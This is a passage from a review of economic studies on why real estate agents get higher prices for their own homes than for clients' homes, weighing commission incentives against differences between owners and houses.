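Later researchers have generally found a premium too, but they disagree about whether agents' own homes take longer to sell. Hayunga and Munneke (2017), in *Examining Both Sides of the Transaction*, note that a study by Xie found higher prices and no significant change in time on market. Bian and colleagues found that agents' homes sold faster. Time on market matters because a nicer house would also sell for more, but wouldn't normally take longer to sell.

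Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. An owner can usually sell sooner by accepting less, so price and time depend on each other. A plain comparison of days on the market includes the days an agent spends holding out for a better price. Several later studies instead estimate price and time together, to test whether an agent's home takes longer to sell than a client's home that sells for the same amount. If agents wait only because waiting gets them more money, the plain comparison will show a longer wait, but the joint estimate may show no difference.

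Hayunga and Munneke estimated the premium in two ways, using the same data on more than 200,000 sales in the Dallas-Fort Worth area from October 2002 to May 2013. In a plain comparison, agents' homes sold for 5.0 percent more than clients' homes and took four days longer to sell. When they estimated price and time jointly, the premium fell to 2.1 percent and the difference in time was no longer significant. They also added other controls to the joint estimate, including how the buyer paid and whether the sale was a foreclosure, so the joint method may not explain the whole change.

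The finding that agents' homes sold faster in Virginia also comes from estimating price and time on market jointly. Bian and colleagues found that, at a given price, agents' homes spent about 45 percent less time on the market. But their equations also imply that a 1 percent higher price lengthens the wait by about 20 percent, and agents' homes sold for 2.4 percent more. The higher price therefore offsets most of the advantage in speed. Solving the two equations together, leaving aside the effect of competing homes nearby, gives a wait about 17 percent shorter. The plain averages are also inconclusive, since agents' homes were on the market for 140 days, longer than the 116 for the whole sample but shorter than the 170 for the client homes that the same agents were selling at the time.

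Relisting also makes the data on time to sale less reliable. The MLS records behind the condominium study do not show whether an owner had already listed the property with another agent. If a client's home sits unsold for four months, then sells a month after the client changes agents, it may appear in the data as a quick sale. Agents selling their own homes rarely have a reason to switch agents, so the records probably understate the wait for clients' homes more than for agents' own. But agents can also restart the count by relisting their own homes, and it isn't clear how often either happens.

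The differences in method do not explain everything. Rutherford and colleagues found that agents' own houses took as long to sell as their clients' houses, but that agents' own condominiums in the same area took longer, so the type of property may matter. The safest reading is that agents often wait somewhat longer to sell their own homes, by days rather than months, but that this is not a regular feature of the market, whereas the price premium appears to be.

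### Old data and one exception

In *Do As I Say and As I Do*, Bono, Benefield and Allen (2021) found no premium for agents selling their own income-producing residential property, such as rented homes, and no difference in time on market. They suggest that people who sell such property usually have more experience than ordinary homeowners, so the agent has less of an information advantage over them. A family selling its only house is more like the clients in the other studies.

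The data behind the main estimates are old. The Illinois and Texas house data end in 2002, the Virginia data in 2009 and the Dallas-Fort Worth data in 2013, all before the 2024 changes to commission rules. All four datasets come from the United States, so they offer no direct evidence on countries where agents work under different arrangements. Owners can also find out much more about prices online than they could in the 1990s, and the premium Levitt and Syverson found was smaller at the end of their study period than at the beginning, so the premium in 2026 may well be lower than the figures in the table below.

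| Study | Homes and place | Years of sales | Price of agents' own homes | Time on market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt and Syverson | Houses, Chicago suburbs | 1992–2002 | 3.7% higher; 2.9% for the same agent | 9.5 days longer; 6.5 for the same agent |
| Rutherford and colleagues, 2005 | Houses, Texas | 1998–2002 | About 4.5% higher | No significant difference |
| Rutherford and colleagues, 2007 | Condominiums, same part of Texas | Published 2007 | 3% to 7% higher | Longer |
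| Bian and colleagues | Homes, central Virginia | 1999–2009 | 2.4% higher | Shorter, by about 45% at a given price |
| Hayunga and Munneke | Houses, Dallas-Fort Worth | 2002–2013 | 2.1% higher; 5.0% in a plain comparison | No significant difference; 4 days longer in a plain comparison |
| Bono and colleagues | Income-producing residential property | Published 2021 | No difference | No difference |

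## The view that commissions make agents serve clients worse

The simplest explanation of the own-home premium is that agents who keep a cent and a half of each extra dollar serve their clients worse than they serve themselves. They might persuade clients to accept early, low offers, or work less hard to find buyers. Owners can protect themselves against slanted advice by learning more about the market, but neglect can only be fixed by an agent with more time or a better reason to spend it on the listing. Slanted advice also makes a client's home sell sooner, while neglect makes it take longer.

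### Why a client would follow slanted advice

Levitt and Syverson argue that even an owner who knows the agent's advice is slanted may do best to follow it. Neither the owner nor a court can observe what the agent knows, so no contract can reward the agent for reporting it truthfully. By the time an offer arrives, the agent has earned 98 percent of the likely commission, according to National Real Estate Forum (2017), a podcast that discussed the research.

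Suppose a buyer offers $295,000 and the agent knows what next week's buyer will pay. The owner knows only that the market may be weak, ordinary or strong, and thinks each is equally likely. As in the earlier example, the agent keeps 1.5 percent of the price and the owner 94 percent, and waiting another week costs the agent $200 and the owner $300.

| Market | Next week's offer | Agent's gain from refusing today | Owner's gain from refusing today | Agent's advice |
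|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $285,000 | −$350 | −$9,700 | Accept |
| Ordinary | $300,000 | −$125 | $4,400 | Accept |
| Strong | $315,000 | $100 | $18,500 | Refuse |

The agent's advice is bad for the owner only in the ordinary market, but an owner who hears "accept" can't tell whether the market is ordinary or weak. Refusing would gain $4,400 in an ordinary market and lose $9,700 in a weak one, an average loss of $2,650, so the owner should accept. Compared with always taking today's offer, following the agent's advice gains the owner about $6,200 on average, always refusing gains $4,400, and following honest advice would gain $7,600. The slant in the agent's advice therefore costs the owner about $1,500, and ignoring the agent would cost the owner about $1,800 more.

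The agent can't be more specific and still be believed. If the owner trusted the word "ordinary", the agent would never use it, because the owner would refuse the offer. The agent has the same reason to call every acceptable offer superb, so the owner learns nothing from the adjective. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves a general version of this result. When an informed adviser's interests differ somewhat from the listener's, the adviser in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Here the ranges are "weak or ordinary" and "strong", and a plain "accept" or "refuse" conveys all the owner can believe.

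An offer of money would be more convincing than the agent's advice alone. Levitt and Syverson point out that an agent could show that an offer is good by promising to pay the owner for accepting it. In the example, a promise of $200 would prove that the market was weak, because selling today would save the agent $350 in a weak market but only $125 in an ordinary one.

The argument requires an owner who is quite unsure whether the market is ordinary or weak. An owner who thought an ordinary market more than 2.2 times as likely as a weak one would do better to refuse the offer, even if the agent said to accept it. An owner who had just seen an identical house next door sell for $300,000 would also know to refuse $295,000. The theory therefore predicts a smaller own-home premium where owners can easily find out what their houses are worth.

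### Where owners know more

Levitt and Syverson tested this prediction in their Illinois data by comparing sales across kinds of block and across years. They sorted blocks by how alike the houses were, using 21 styles such as ranch, colonial and Tudor. For each block with at least three sales, they squared each style's share of the sales and added up the squares. A block of nothing but ranches scores 1, and a block split evenly among four styles scores 0.25. Owners on high-scoring blocks can learn a lot from their neighbors' sale prices. Owners in later years could also look up prices on the *Chicago Tribune* website, search a limited version of the MLS and get estimates from online services.

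| Homes compared | Own-home premium | Extra days on market | Premium after interest for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks with the most similar houses | 2.3% | 5.1 (not significant) | 2.0% |
| Blocks in between | 3.9% | 11.9 | 3.2% |
| Blocks with the most varied houses | 4.3% | 9.5 | 3.8% |
| Listed 1992–1995 | 4.9% | 15.2 | 4.1% |
| Listed 1996–1999 | 3.2% | 8.0 | 2.8% |
| Listed 2000–2002 | 2.9% | 2.5 (not significant) | 2.8% |

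The premium was nearly twice as large on the most varied blocks as on the most uniform ones, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Levitt and Syverson got similar results when they measured variety by how far sale prices on a block differed from the block's average.

Unrecorded differences in quality could also explain the result. A list of features describes a house less completely on a street of Victorians, bungalows and modern houses than on a street of identical ranches. If agents own better houses in ways that the MLS doesn't record, those differences can be larger on the varied street. The premium would then be larger there even if agents gave every client perfect advice.

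Comparing years avoids some of this difficulty, because nothing suggests that agents' taste in houses declined during the 1990s. But the market changed along with the technology. By the study's estimates, comparable houses sold for about two-thirds more in 2002 than in 1992, and they sold about 45 days faster in 2000 than in 1993. When good offers come quickly, a hasty agent costs the client less, whether or not the client uses the internet. The timing also doesn't fit the internet explanation especially well. Most of the fall in the premium came between the first period and the second, when public use of the internet was just becoming widespread. After subtracting interest for the longer wait, the premium didn't fall between the second period and the third.

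### Buyers without agents

Levitt and Syverson also looked at sales in which the buyer had no separate agent. In these sales the seller's agent deals with the buyer directly, and nobody better informed can contradict what the agent says about the market. The own-home premium was 5.2 percent, compared with 3.3 percent when the buyer had an agent. The working paper's introduction gives the difference as 1.7 percentage points, but its estimates imply 1.9. For clients' homes, whether the buyer had an agent made practically no difference to the price.

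The agent's pay could explain why only agent-owners benefited. If a $300,000 house sells to a buyer without an agent, the seller's agent keeps $9,000 instead of $4,500. Suppose the agent could push this buyer to pay 1.9 percent ($5,700) more, but might drive the buyer away. The house would then sell for $300,000 to the next buyer, who has an agent. An agent acting for a client would earn $171 more if the push worked and lose $4,500 if it failed, so pushing increases the agent's pay on average only if the chance of losing the buyer is below about 4 percent. An agent selling their own house would gain the whole $5,700, so pushing could make sense even if the buyer were slightly more likely to leave than to stay.

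Of the three comparisons, this one best separates the effect of pay from the effect of the house's quality. Hidden quality could produce the pattern only if buyers without agents disproportionately bought the best of the agents' own houses but not the best of the clients' houses. But the comparison is better evidence about how hard agents bargain than about whether they talk owners into accepting early offers, because an agent could bargain less hard with a client's unrepresented buyer without giving the client any bad advice.

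### Working less hard for clients

The other version of the view concerns effort. An agent who bears the whole cost of an extra open house has little reason to hold one for a client. In the model that Bian and colleagues use, an agent's own listing works like a client's listing with a very large commission. An agent who is selling their own home works more hours in total but spends fewer hours on clients.

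The Virginia data made it possible to test this by comparing clients with one another. About 11 percent of the client homes in the sample (1,215) were on the market while the client's agent was also selling a home they owned. Because both groups are clients, it doesn't matter whether agents own nicer houses or are more patient sellers than other people.

Clients competing with their own agent sold their homes for 1.3 percent less, or about $1,800, and waited 56 percent longer at a given price. When the price and time equations are solved together, as for the agents' own homes, the wait is about 35 percent longer, or 41 days, and the price is about 0.8 percent lower. The paper's abstract reports a price 1.8 percent lower and a wait 30 to 46 percent longer. These estimates suggest neglect more than slanted advice, since a client whose agent had pressed for a quick, cheap sale would not have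 waited longer.

The effect on time is more reliable than the effect on price. Bian and colleagues found a longer wait with every method they tried on the full sample, though only barely when they matched each affected client with a similar one. The effect on price reached 1.9 percent during the 1999 to 2006 boom, but was indistinguishable from zero after 2006, in a plain price regression and in the matched sample.

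The affected clients' agents were also busier, averaging 245 listings over the eleven years against 107 for the whole sample, and 35 percent of the clients' homes were new, against 18 percent. Some of the delay might come from busy agents selling for builders. The equations adjust for both differences, but perhaps not completely. In the end, 67 percent of the affected clients sold, close to the 68 percent for all listings. The neglect, if that is what it was, seems mainly to have delayed their sales.

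Bian and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring agents who are selling a home of their own to tell their clients. This would cost little, and owners can already ask an agent about it before signing.

### A small premium in rentals

Rentals provide another test because agents usually earn a flat fee. Lopez (2022), in *Is there a Principal-Agency Problem with Real Estate Agents in Rental Markets?*, studied more than 270,000 leases that agents arranged in Las Vegas between 2009 and 2019. Landlords there commonly pay around $600 once a tenant signs, which the landlord's brokerage splits with the one that found the tenant. The agent's marginal share of the rent is therefore zero. If only marginal share mattered, agents would be expected to do much better for themselves than for clients.

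Agents got only 0.7 percent more for their own rentals than for clients' comparable ones, about $9 a month, and 1.1 percent more for rentals belonging to relatives or firms they were connected with. Both kinds of property spent about one day less on the market than clients' rentals. At local rates of return, an extra $9 a month in rent adds about $1,165 to a property's value, less than half the $3,200 premium that Lopez had earlier estimated for agents' own home sales in the same area.

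Part of the reason may be that landlords are in a hurry too. On a typical lease of $1,290 a month, an extra 1 percent brings in about $155 over a year, but an empty home loses that much rent in less than four days. By contrast, a seller whose $300,000 house costs $300 a week to keep could wait ten weeks for an extra 1 percent and break even. So a rental agent who urges a landlord to take the first decent tenant is often giving good advice, even though the agent gains nothing by waiting.

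Lopez suggests further reasons: finding a tenant takes little work, landlords can judge the result more easily, and many of them will need an agent again. The premium was lower where market rents were easy to observe, which agrees with Levitt and Syverson's prediction about information. It was also lower when the agent was experienced. But the MLS doesn't record the fee each landlord agreed to pay, and Lopez learned the usual fee from people in the business. The study shows that a flat fee can coexist with good service, but it can't show that the fee causes good service.

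### Ruling out the alternatives

Levitt and Syverson also argue for slanted advice by elimination. More attractive houses or harder work could explain why agents' homes in Illinois sold for more, but those homes should then have sold sooner, not later. Greater patience would explain both the higher price and the longer wait, but the amount of patience required is implausible. A client who gives up 3.7 percent of the price to sell 9.5 days earlier is in effect paying interest at the rate *r* that solves

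(1 + r/365)^9.5 = 1.037,

which is about 140 percent a year, against the 20 percent that Levitt and Syverson used to adjust the premium. Their smaller estimates for the same agent, 2.9 percent and 6.5 days, imply an even higher rate of about 160 percent. They also doubt that agents are less afraid of risk than other sellers, because a fall in house prices cuts an agent's income as well as the value of the agent's home.

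The 140 percent figure shows that patience alone can't explain the premium, but patience and a better house together could. If a better house accounted for 3 points of the premium, the client would be giving up only 0.7 percent for the earlier sale, which works out to 27 percent a year. That rate is high but not absurd for someone who has already bought another house.

The claim that better houses sell sooner is also doubtful. In Levitt and Syverson's estimates, houses whose listings mentioned "granite" sold for more but took 12 days longer to sell, and those with "gourmet" in the listing took 9 days longer. "Immaculate" houses sold 13 days sooner. Good condition seems to speed up a sale, while expensive fittings may slow it down, perhaps because fewer buyers want to pay for them. These features can't explain the main result, because Levitt and Syverson controlled for them. But if agents'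 homes had other expensive features that the listings left out, those could have raised both the price and the time to sale.

More basically, the argument by elimination requires that agents' homes take longer to sell. The studies of Texas houses and Virginia homes did not find that they do. Even in Illinois, the extra wait wasn't significant in 2000 to 2002 or on the most uniform blocks, yet agents still got premiums of 2.9 and 2.3 percent, respectively, on their own homes. In those cases, agents working harder on their own sales or owning better houses would explain the results as well as slanted advice to clients does.

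Agents may serve clients worse even if their own homes don't take longer to sell, because slanted advice and neglect change time on market in opposite directions. A mixture of the two would explain the conflicting studies, but it also makes almost any result for time on market compatible with this view. Better evidence comes from situations in which agents' knowledge or incentives differ. The premium roughly halves where owners can easily see what similar houses sell for, so information could plausibly account for about 2 percentage points of a 4 or 5 percent premium. The rest might come from the information advantage agents still have in those places, from neglect, or from differences between the houses.

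### Reputation and referrals

An agent who wants to stay in business has reasons to treat clients well beyond the commission on one sale. A satisfied seller may recommend the agent to neighbors, and one recommendation that leads to a $300,000 sale is worth $4,500, as much as the agent would earn by raising a client's price by $300,000. Levitt and Syverson reply that if reputation disciplined agents, there would be no systematic gap between the prices they get for their own homes and for their clients'. The gap does show that reputation doesn't discipline agents perfectly, but it might be far larger if reputation didn't matter at all.

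Agents can only build a reputation on what clients notice. Levitt and Syverson cite Hubbard's work on vehicle inspectors in California, who tended to pass cars they could have earned money by repairing, because lenient inspectors got repeat business. A home seller may praise an agent for a sale in the first week without knowing that another buyer would have paid $10,000 more in the fifth week.

Sellers who are leaving town provide a test of this view, because they are less likely to send the agent new business. Shi and Tapia (2016), in *The Disciplining Effect of Concern for Referrals*, compared them with sellers who stayed in the area. The departing sellers' homes were more likely to sell, and they sold faster and for less. People with a new job waiting are in a hurry to sell, which Shi and Tapia tried to control for. The pattern was also weaker among sellers who were better at evaluating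 and monitoring agents. Haste alone wouldn't obviously explain that, since a knowledgeable seller can be in as much of a hurry as anyone else. The pattern was stronger for agents who placed more value on their reputation, as we would expect if the prospect of referrals kept those agents from pushing for a quick sale at a lower price.

An earlier draft gave a different result for time. Shi and Tapia (2009), in *The Disciplining Effect of Concern for Referrals for Better Informed Agents*, reported that homes of sellers moving out of state took longer to sell than those of sellers who stayed, with no gain in price. Among the movers, uninformed sellers sold sooner and for less than informed ones. Shi and Tapia concluded that the prospect of referrals makes agents less likely to neglect clients or manipulate information. The change in the main result for time is a reason not to rely too heavily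 on either version, but in both, uninformed sellers with no referrals to offer got worse prices.

Formal complaints may have a similar effect to referrals. *Misconduct complaints and agents’ incentives*, a study of home sales in Quebec, links complaints against agents to higher sale prices and interprets this as a sign that the agents had become less self-interested.

Agents also depend on their reputation with one another, because any of them may bring the buyer for a colleague's next listing. An agent who bargains hard for one client may find the next deal harder to make. *Building social capital at the expense of principals* reports that houses sell for less when the two agents in the deal have worked together before. A seller looking for an agent with a good name in the local trade may therefore find one whom other agents like for not bargaining hard.

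## The view that the owners differ

A rival view holds that agents get more for their own homes because they differ from other owners, not because they serve clients badly. The ordinary client may be in more of a hurry, know less about bargaining or own a house in worse condition. In that case, an agent could give every client honest advice and full effort and still get more for their own house, and a different commission wouldn't close the gap. *Information Frictions in Real Estate Markets*, a review by Broxterman and Zhou (2022), cites three newer studies that distinguish more kinds of owner and put the premium at 1.4 to 1.6 percent, compared with the 3.7 percent Levitt and Syverson found.

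### Clients in a hurry

The clients in sales records include not only families but also banks selling foreclosed houses, government agencies, and relocation companies that handle the homes of transferred employees. *Who Is “Misleading” Whom in Real Estate Transactions?* (Xie, 2018) used MLS records from Indiana and put these institutions in their own categories. It was mainly the institutions' homes that sold for less, and sooner, than agents' own.

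A bank that sells houses every week knows the market better than a family selling its only home, so if agents were using slanted advice to exploit ignorance, the gap should be larger for the family. Xie's explanation is that institutions willingly accept less to sell sooner.

Only extreme haste would lower the price very much, though. In the stopping example, an agent-owner with weekly costs of $500 sells for $316,800 on average. An institution with weekly costs of $1,500 would get about $314,500, only 0.7 percent less. The gap would reach 3 percent only if the institution's costs were about $8,000 a week. Foreclosed houses are also often in poor condition, which may explain some of what looks like haste.

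Xie also found that the gap came mainly from agents with little or moderate experience. This is hard to explain on either view, because veterans should have the largest information advantage over clients and should also bargain best for their own houses. On the commission view, veterans may treat clients better because they have more referrals to lose. On the rival view, some of the less experienced agents may be investors who got a license mainly to trade their own houses, which they renovate before selling.

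The mix of sellers probably also explains most of the fall in Hayunga and Munneke's estimate for Dallas-Fort Worth, from 5.0 percent to 2.1. Estimating price and time on market jointly seems to have contributed little, because doubling a home's time on market lowers its price by only about half a percent, and the difference here was four days. But about a third of the sellers were companies, government agencies or estates, and 14 percent of the sales were foreclosures, which brought about 15 percent less than other sales. None of the foreclosures were agents' own homes. Multiplying each group's discount by its share of the sales suggests that these sellers lowered the average client's price by roughly 3.5 percent, more than enough to account for the change. This calculation is crude, because foreclosed houses often stand empty, and the simple estimate already allowed for vacancy, so it may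 have captured part of the foreclosure discount.

At a given price, the joint estimate is that agents' homes take 3.5 percent longer to sell, with a margin of error running from about 2 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. Because that range includes zero, the difference in time on market is no longer detectable. But the range also includes the plain estimate of 6.6 percent longer, so the result doesn't show that the difference disappeared.

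Institutional sellers can't explain the premium in every study. The Dallas-Fort Worth data cover the foreclosure crisis, but the Illinois data end in 2002, when banks were probably selling far fewer houses. Excluding run-down houses in Illinois barely changed the premium. Studies that separate institutions from families also still find a premium of 1.4 to 2.1 percent, or $4,200 to $6,300 on a $300,000 house.

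### When agents are the buyers

Hayunga and Munneke also looked at agents' purchases, because an agent buying a home for themselves has no client to neglect or mislead. Agents paid 1.2 percent less than individuals did for comparable homes. The homes they bought had been on the market about 5 percent longer than others at the same price, so they weren't simply getting to new listings first. Knowledge or bargaining skill might explain both this discount and the higher prices agents get when they sell their own homes.

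But commissions can still affect this comparison. Most other buyers have agents too, and as Kryzanowski and colleagues point out, those agents earn more when the price is higher. Broxterman and Zhou therefore treat agents' discounts as evidence of a conflict of interest on the buying side. An agent who buys a home could also give up the buyer's agent's commission in return for a lower price. On a $300,000 house, the discount is $3,600 and the traditional buyer's-side commission is $9,000, so giving up less than half of the commission could produce the whole discount without any skill.

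Commissions are a less likely explanation in Singapore, where buyers usually don't pay an agent. Agarwal, He and colleagues (2019), in *Do real estate agents have information advantages in housing markets?*, matched more than 100,000 sales of private apartments and condominiums between 1995 and 2012 with the official register of agents. Agents paid 2.54 percent less than other buyers for comparable homes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that agents were taking a commission as a lower price. Understating a sale price is illegal, and banks base their loans on the recorded price, so an agent who understated it would have had to put up more cash.

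About 20 percent of the discount came from choosing homes with lower asking prices, and about 70 percent came from bargaining the price down further than other buyers did. The bargaining is better evidence of an advantage, because a home with a low asking price may just be a worse home.

The discount also depended on the seller. Agents paid less when they bought from ordinary individuals or from sellers in legal trouble, but got no discount from investors. They paid bankrupt sellers less only after the bankruptcy appeared in court records, which suggests that part of their advantage came from knowing who was desperate.

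Broxterman and Zhou report that the discount disappeared after Singapore banned agents in 2010 from representing both sides of a sale. The ban wouldn't have made agents worse at bargaining, but it might have cut off some of their private information about sellers. Singapore also created a new regulator for agents that year, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

### The two assumptions in the bargaining model

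A high sale price could mean that the agent bargained well or that the house was better than the records show. Hayunga and Munneke tried to separate the two by combining agents' sales with their purchases. With only agents and individuals in the market, their model is

log(price) = (recorded features) + *b* × (S − B) + *d* × (S + B) + error,

where S equals 1 if the seller is an agent, B equals 1 if the buyer is an agent, and both are otherwise 0. The number *b* is the agent's bargaining power, which raises the price when an agent sells and lowers it when an agent buys. The number *d* is the value of unrecorded features in the homes that agents trade, which raises the price in both cases. An agent selling to an individual therefore gets *b* + *d* more than usual, and an agent buying from an individual pays *b* − *d* less.

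This works only if agents gain as much from bargaining when they buy as when they sell, and if the homes they buy are as good, in unrecorded ways, as the homes they sell. Then *b* is half the difference between the selling effect and the buying effect, and *d* is half their sum.

| Compared with individuals | Agents | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling | 2.1% higher | 3.3% lower |
| Price when buying | 1.2% lower | 11.3% lower |
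| Bargaining power (*b*) | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Unrecorded features (*d*) | 0.5% | −7.3% |

Companies sell houses for less than individuals do, but they buy for so much less that they count in the model as strong bargainers who trade in cheap ones.

Caudill and Mixon (2020), in *Estimating Bargaining Power in Real Estate Pricing Models*, show that the model only rearranges the simple estimates. It adds no information about the houses, so it can't correct for missing data on quality. On 8,243 apartment sales in Corsica, the two versions fitted the prices equally well and gave the same value for each recorded feature. The bottom two rows of the table can likewise be calculated from the top two.

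The assumption of equal bargaining matters little, because without it agents still gain 3.3 percent in total from buying and selling, though how much comes from each can't be determined from the data. The assumption about quality matters far more. If agents tend to buy shabby houses and improve them, the homes they sell are better than those they buy. An unrecorded improvement worth 2 percent would reduce *b* from 1.7 to about 0.7 percent, and one worth 3.3 percent would reduce it to zero. The same doubt applies to companies, which Hayunga and Munneke think are mostly investors.

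The estimate for agents was fairly stable. In neighborhoods where agents traded, *b* was 1.6 percent during the boom of 2002 to 2005, the same during the slump that followed, and 2.7 percent in the recovery from 2010, so agents were not just buying from desperate owners in the slump. Broxterman and Zhou report that the version published in 2021 puts both the selling premium and the buying discount at 1.4 percent. A University of Georgia press article about that version, *Who you bargain against can impact your home price*, gives higher figures of 3.4 percent for agents and about 8 percent for investors. These match the sum of the draft's bargaining gains from buying and selling, so they shouldn't be compared with the premium on a sale.

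Even a correct value of *b* wouldn't show whether clients get poor service, because it compares agents with individuals, most of whom have agents working for them. If those agents bargain weakly, the individuals will look like weak bargainers.

Skill is also an odd explanation for the selling premium, because clients pay agents for that skill. It can explain the gap only if clients don't get its full benefit even from a loyal agent, for example because they make the final decision and may ignore good advice. Hayunga, in the University of Georgia article, points to homeowners' inexperience, but homeowners hire agents to make up for that inexperience.

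### Better houses

The descriptions in listings may show whether agents own better houses. In Illinois, controlling for the wording barely lowered the premium. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, got a very different result with a method that identifies the informative wording. The working paper, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, reports that agents in Phoenix and Atlanta sold their own houses for 3 to 4 percent more when the analysis left out the text, but that the premium disappeared when the text was included. Liu and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had mistaken the effects of unrecorded features for the effects of agents' information advantage.

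This is probably the strongest evidence against the commission view. But agents write the descriptions, and may write better ones for their own houses. If a better advertisement raises the price, controlling for the wording also removes some of the effect of working harder. This matters less if the words that reduced the premium were ones like "granite", which describe the house no matter who writes them, than if they were ones like "stunning", which may only reflect the agent's effort.

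### Relatives of agents

Lopez (2021), in *Asymmetric information and personal affiliations in brokered housing transactions*, found that sellers with a real estate license got about 1.6 percent ($3,200) more for their homes than sellers without one. Both views also have to explain why the spouses, siblings, parents and other close connections of licensed agents got about the same premium without holding a license themselves.

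On the commission view, relatives do well because they get honest advice. Suppose an agent sells her brother's house. She still keeps only 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, but she also cares about the 94 cents that go to him. She tells him when an offer is low and holds an extra open house. The brother has no training, so his bargaining skill can't explain the premium. If this view is right, other clients could get the same premium from an agent who cared as much about them.

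Lopez interpreted a similar result this way in his later study of Las Vegas rentals, suggesting that agents probably work as hard for relatives as for themselves. Relatives' rentals also appeared to do better when the listing agent, rather than the owner, managed the property, which suggests that the agent's work mattered.

The rival view is that agents' relatives own better homes or sell them under better conditions. An agent might tell a brother which house to buy and which repairs will pay for themselves. The house could then be worth more than the records suggest when he sells it, even if the agent treats him like any other client. Lopez found that both agents and their relatives appeared to use their information to time the market. A spouse's home is usually the agent's home too, so an equal premium for spouses wouldn't be surprising. Siblings and parents who live elsewhere provide a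 better test.

Relatives may also be more patient than other sellers. Lopez found that agents and their relatives withdrew their homes from the market more often than other owners did, which fits a willingness to wait for a better price. But Broxterman and Zhou report that the agents' homes in Lopez's study sold 8 percent faster. If relisting a home restarts the count of days on the market, frequent withdrawals could make these homes appear to sell faster even if their owners waited longer. Honest advice may also make owners more patient, since an owner who knows that an offer is low has a reason to wait.

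Agents who had also trained as appraisers, and so knew more about valuing property, had an even larger advantage over other sellers. The commission can't explain why they did better than other agents, because all agents keep nearly the whole price when they sell their own homes. Better houses don't easily explain it either, unless appraisers are especially good at choosing which houses to buy or which improvements to make. The result suggests that knowing what a house is worth helps the owner sell it for more.

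Both views can explain that, because knowing more helps an owner bargain and gives an agent more to withhold from a client. Lopez also found that the gap was smaller where public property records were informative, which fits both views for the same reason. The evidence from relatives is stronger because it makes it unlikely that the premium depends mainly on the owner's own expertise, though it doesn't rule out the possibility that the houses were better.

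### Observations that would separate the views

The ideal test would change how well the agent serves the owner while keeping the owner and the house the same.

| Observation | Prediction if agents serve clients worse | Prediction if the owners differ |
|---|---|---|
| A relative of an agent sells through an unrelated agent | The premium shrinks or disappears | Most of the premium remains |
| An ordinary owner resells a house bought from an agent | The house loses its premium | The premium remains if the house is better, but not if the agent was a better bargainer |
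| An agent with appraisal training sells a client's house | The client gets little of the benefit | A loyal agent passes on most of the benefit |
| Agents get a larger share of each extra dollar from similar clients with similar houses | Clients' prices rise | Clients' prices hardly change |

The relatives provide a fairly clean test if they choose an unrelated agent for an ordinary reason, such as living in another city, but a misleading one if they do so because the house is hard to sell. The resale test would need a record of renovations, because a new owner may let the house deteriorate or improve it further.

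According to the commission view, agents get less for clients' homes because they keep only a small share of each extra dollar, so the most direct test is to change their pay. But clients who choose to pay more may also be more patient or own more unusual houses. The best evidence would come from a change in pay that neither the client nor the agent chose.

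## What happens when the agent's pay changes

A commission gives the agent a small share of each extra dollar of price, but it is also a completion fee, paid only if the sale closes. If clients lose money because that share is small, agents with a larger share should get higher prices. If the completion fee harms them, agents should favor whichever deal pays them most or closes soonest. Existing contracts change the two incentives in different ways. The table assumes a $300,000 house and the traditional 6 percent commission, and leaves out any fixed fees the agent owes the firm.

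| Arrangement | Agent's pay if the house sells | Agent's pay if it doesn't | Agent's gain from an extra $10,000 of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent gives half to the firm | $4,500 | $0 | $150 |
| Seller's agent gives the firm no share | $9,000 | $0 | $300 |
| Seller's agent charges $500 in advance | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| One agent serves both sides and gives half to the firm | $9,000 | $0 | $300 |

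### Agents who keep the whole commission

Munneke and Yavas (2001), in *Incentives and Performance in Real Estate Brokerage*, compared agents at full-commission firms such as RE/MAX with agents who split each commission. They predicted that both groups would sell homes for the same price and in the same expected time, and their data supported this. One possible reason is that agents who keep more of each commission have more reason to take on extra listings, which leaves them less time for each client.

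Levitt and Syverson give this result little weight because the data set was small. In the stopping example, doubling the agent's share raises the average price by only 1.6 percent and lengthens the wait by about half a week. A small sample could easily miss differences of that size.

The agents also chose their own contracts. BizWest's *Ownership stakes, high commissions characterize firms* reports that agents at one RE/MAX office in Colorado paid about $25,000 in fixed fees instead of sharing their commissions. An agent who would otherwise give up half of each $9,000 commission comes out ahead only by selling at least six $300,000 houses in the period the fees cover. Busy agents therefore have the most reason to choose fixed fees, and Levitt and Syverson suspect that RE/MAX attracts the most productive agents. If those agents are also better at selling, comparing them with other agents should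 exaggerate the benefit of a larger share, so Munneke and Yavas's finding of no benefit is more convincing.

A later study, *Intra-Firm Real Estate Brokerage Compensation Choices And Agent Performance* (2008), did find a difference, with full-commission agents selling homes faster and for more money. If a larger share of the commission only made agents more patient, their homes should have taken longer to sell. The faster sales and higher prices suggest greater skill or effort. The larger share may have encouraged the effort, but the study treats full-commission agents as more skilled to begin with, so it can't show that the contract caused the better results.

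### Flat fees and discount brokers

Owners can also hire an agent whose pay doesn't rise with the sale price. In *Do Laws Influence the Cost of Real Estate Brokerage Services?*, Nanda, Clapp and Pancak (2016) describe one company that advertised entry in the MLS for $249, and another that charged $350 plus 2.5 percent to list the home and help negotiate the contract. The owner still had to show the house.

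Nanda and colleagues summarize three studies of such services. In a 2008 study separate from their work on agents' own homes, Levitt and Syverson found that homes listed with flat-fee agents sold for about the same price as other homes but took longer to sell. They concluded that the lower fee made up for the delay. Wiley, Zumpano and Benefield (2011) found no significant difference in sale price or time to sell. Rutherford and Yavas (2012) found that discount brokers' listings sold at similar prices but were less likely to sell and took longer.

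Other results are more favorable to cheap services. *Sale Price, Marketing Time, and Limited Service Listings* reports that limited-service listings sold faster and for significantly more. The differences varied with the home's value and the local market. A study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta covered 2.3 million sales in Charlotte, Minneapolis and Houston between 2000 and 2019. According to HousingWire, it found that homes listed with flat-fee agents sold for 1 to 4 percent more.

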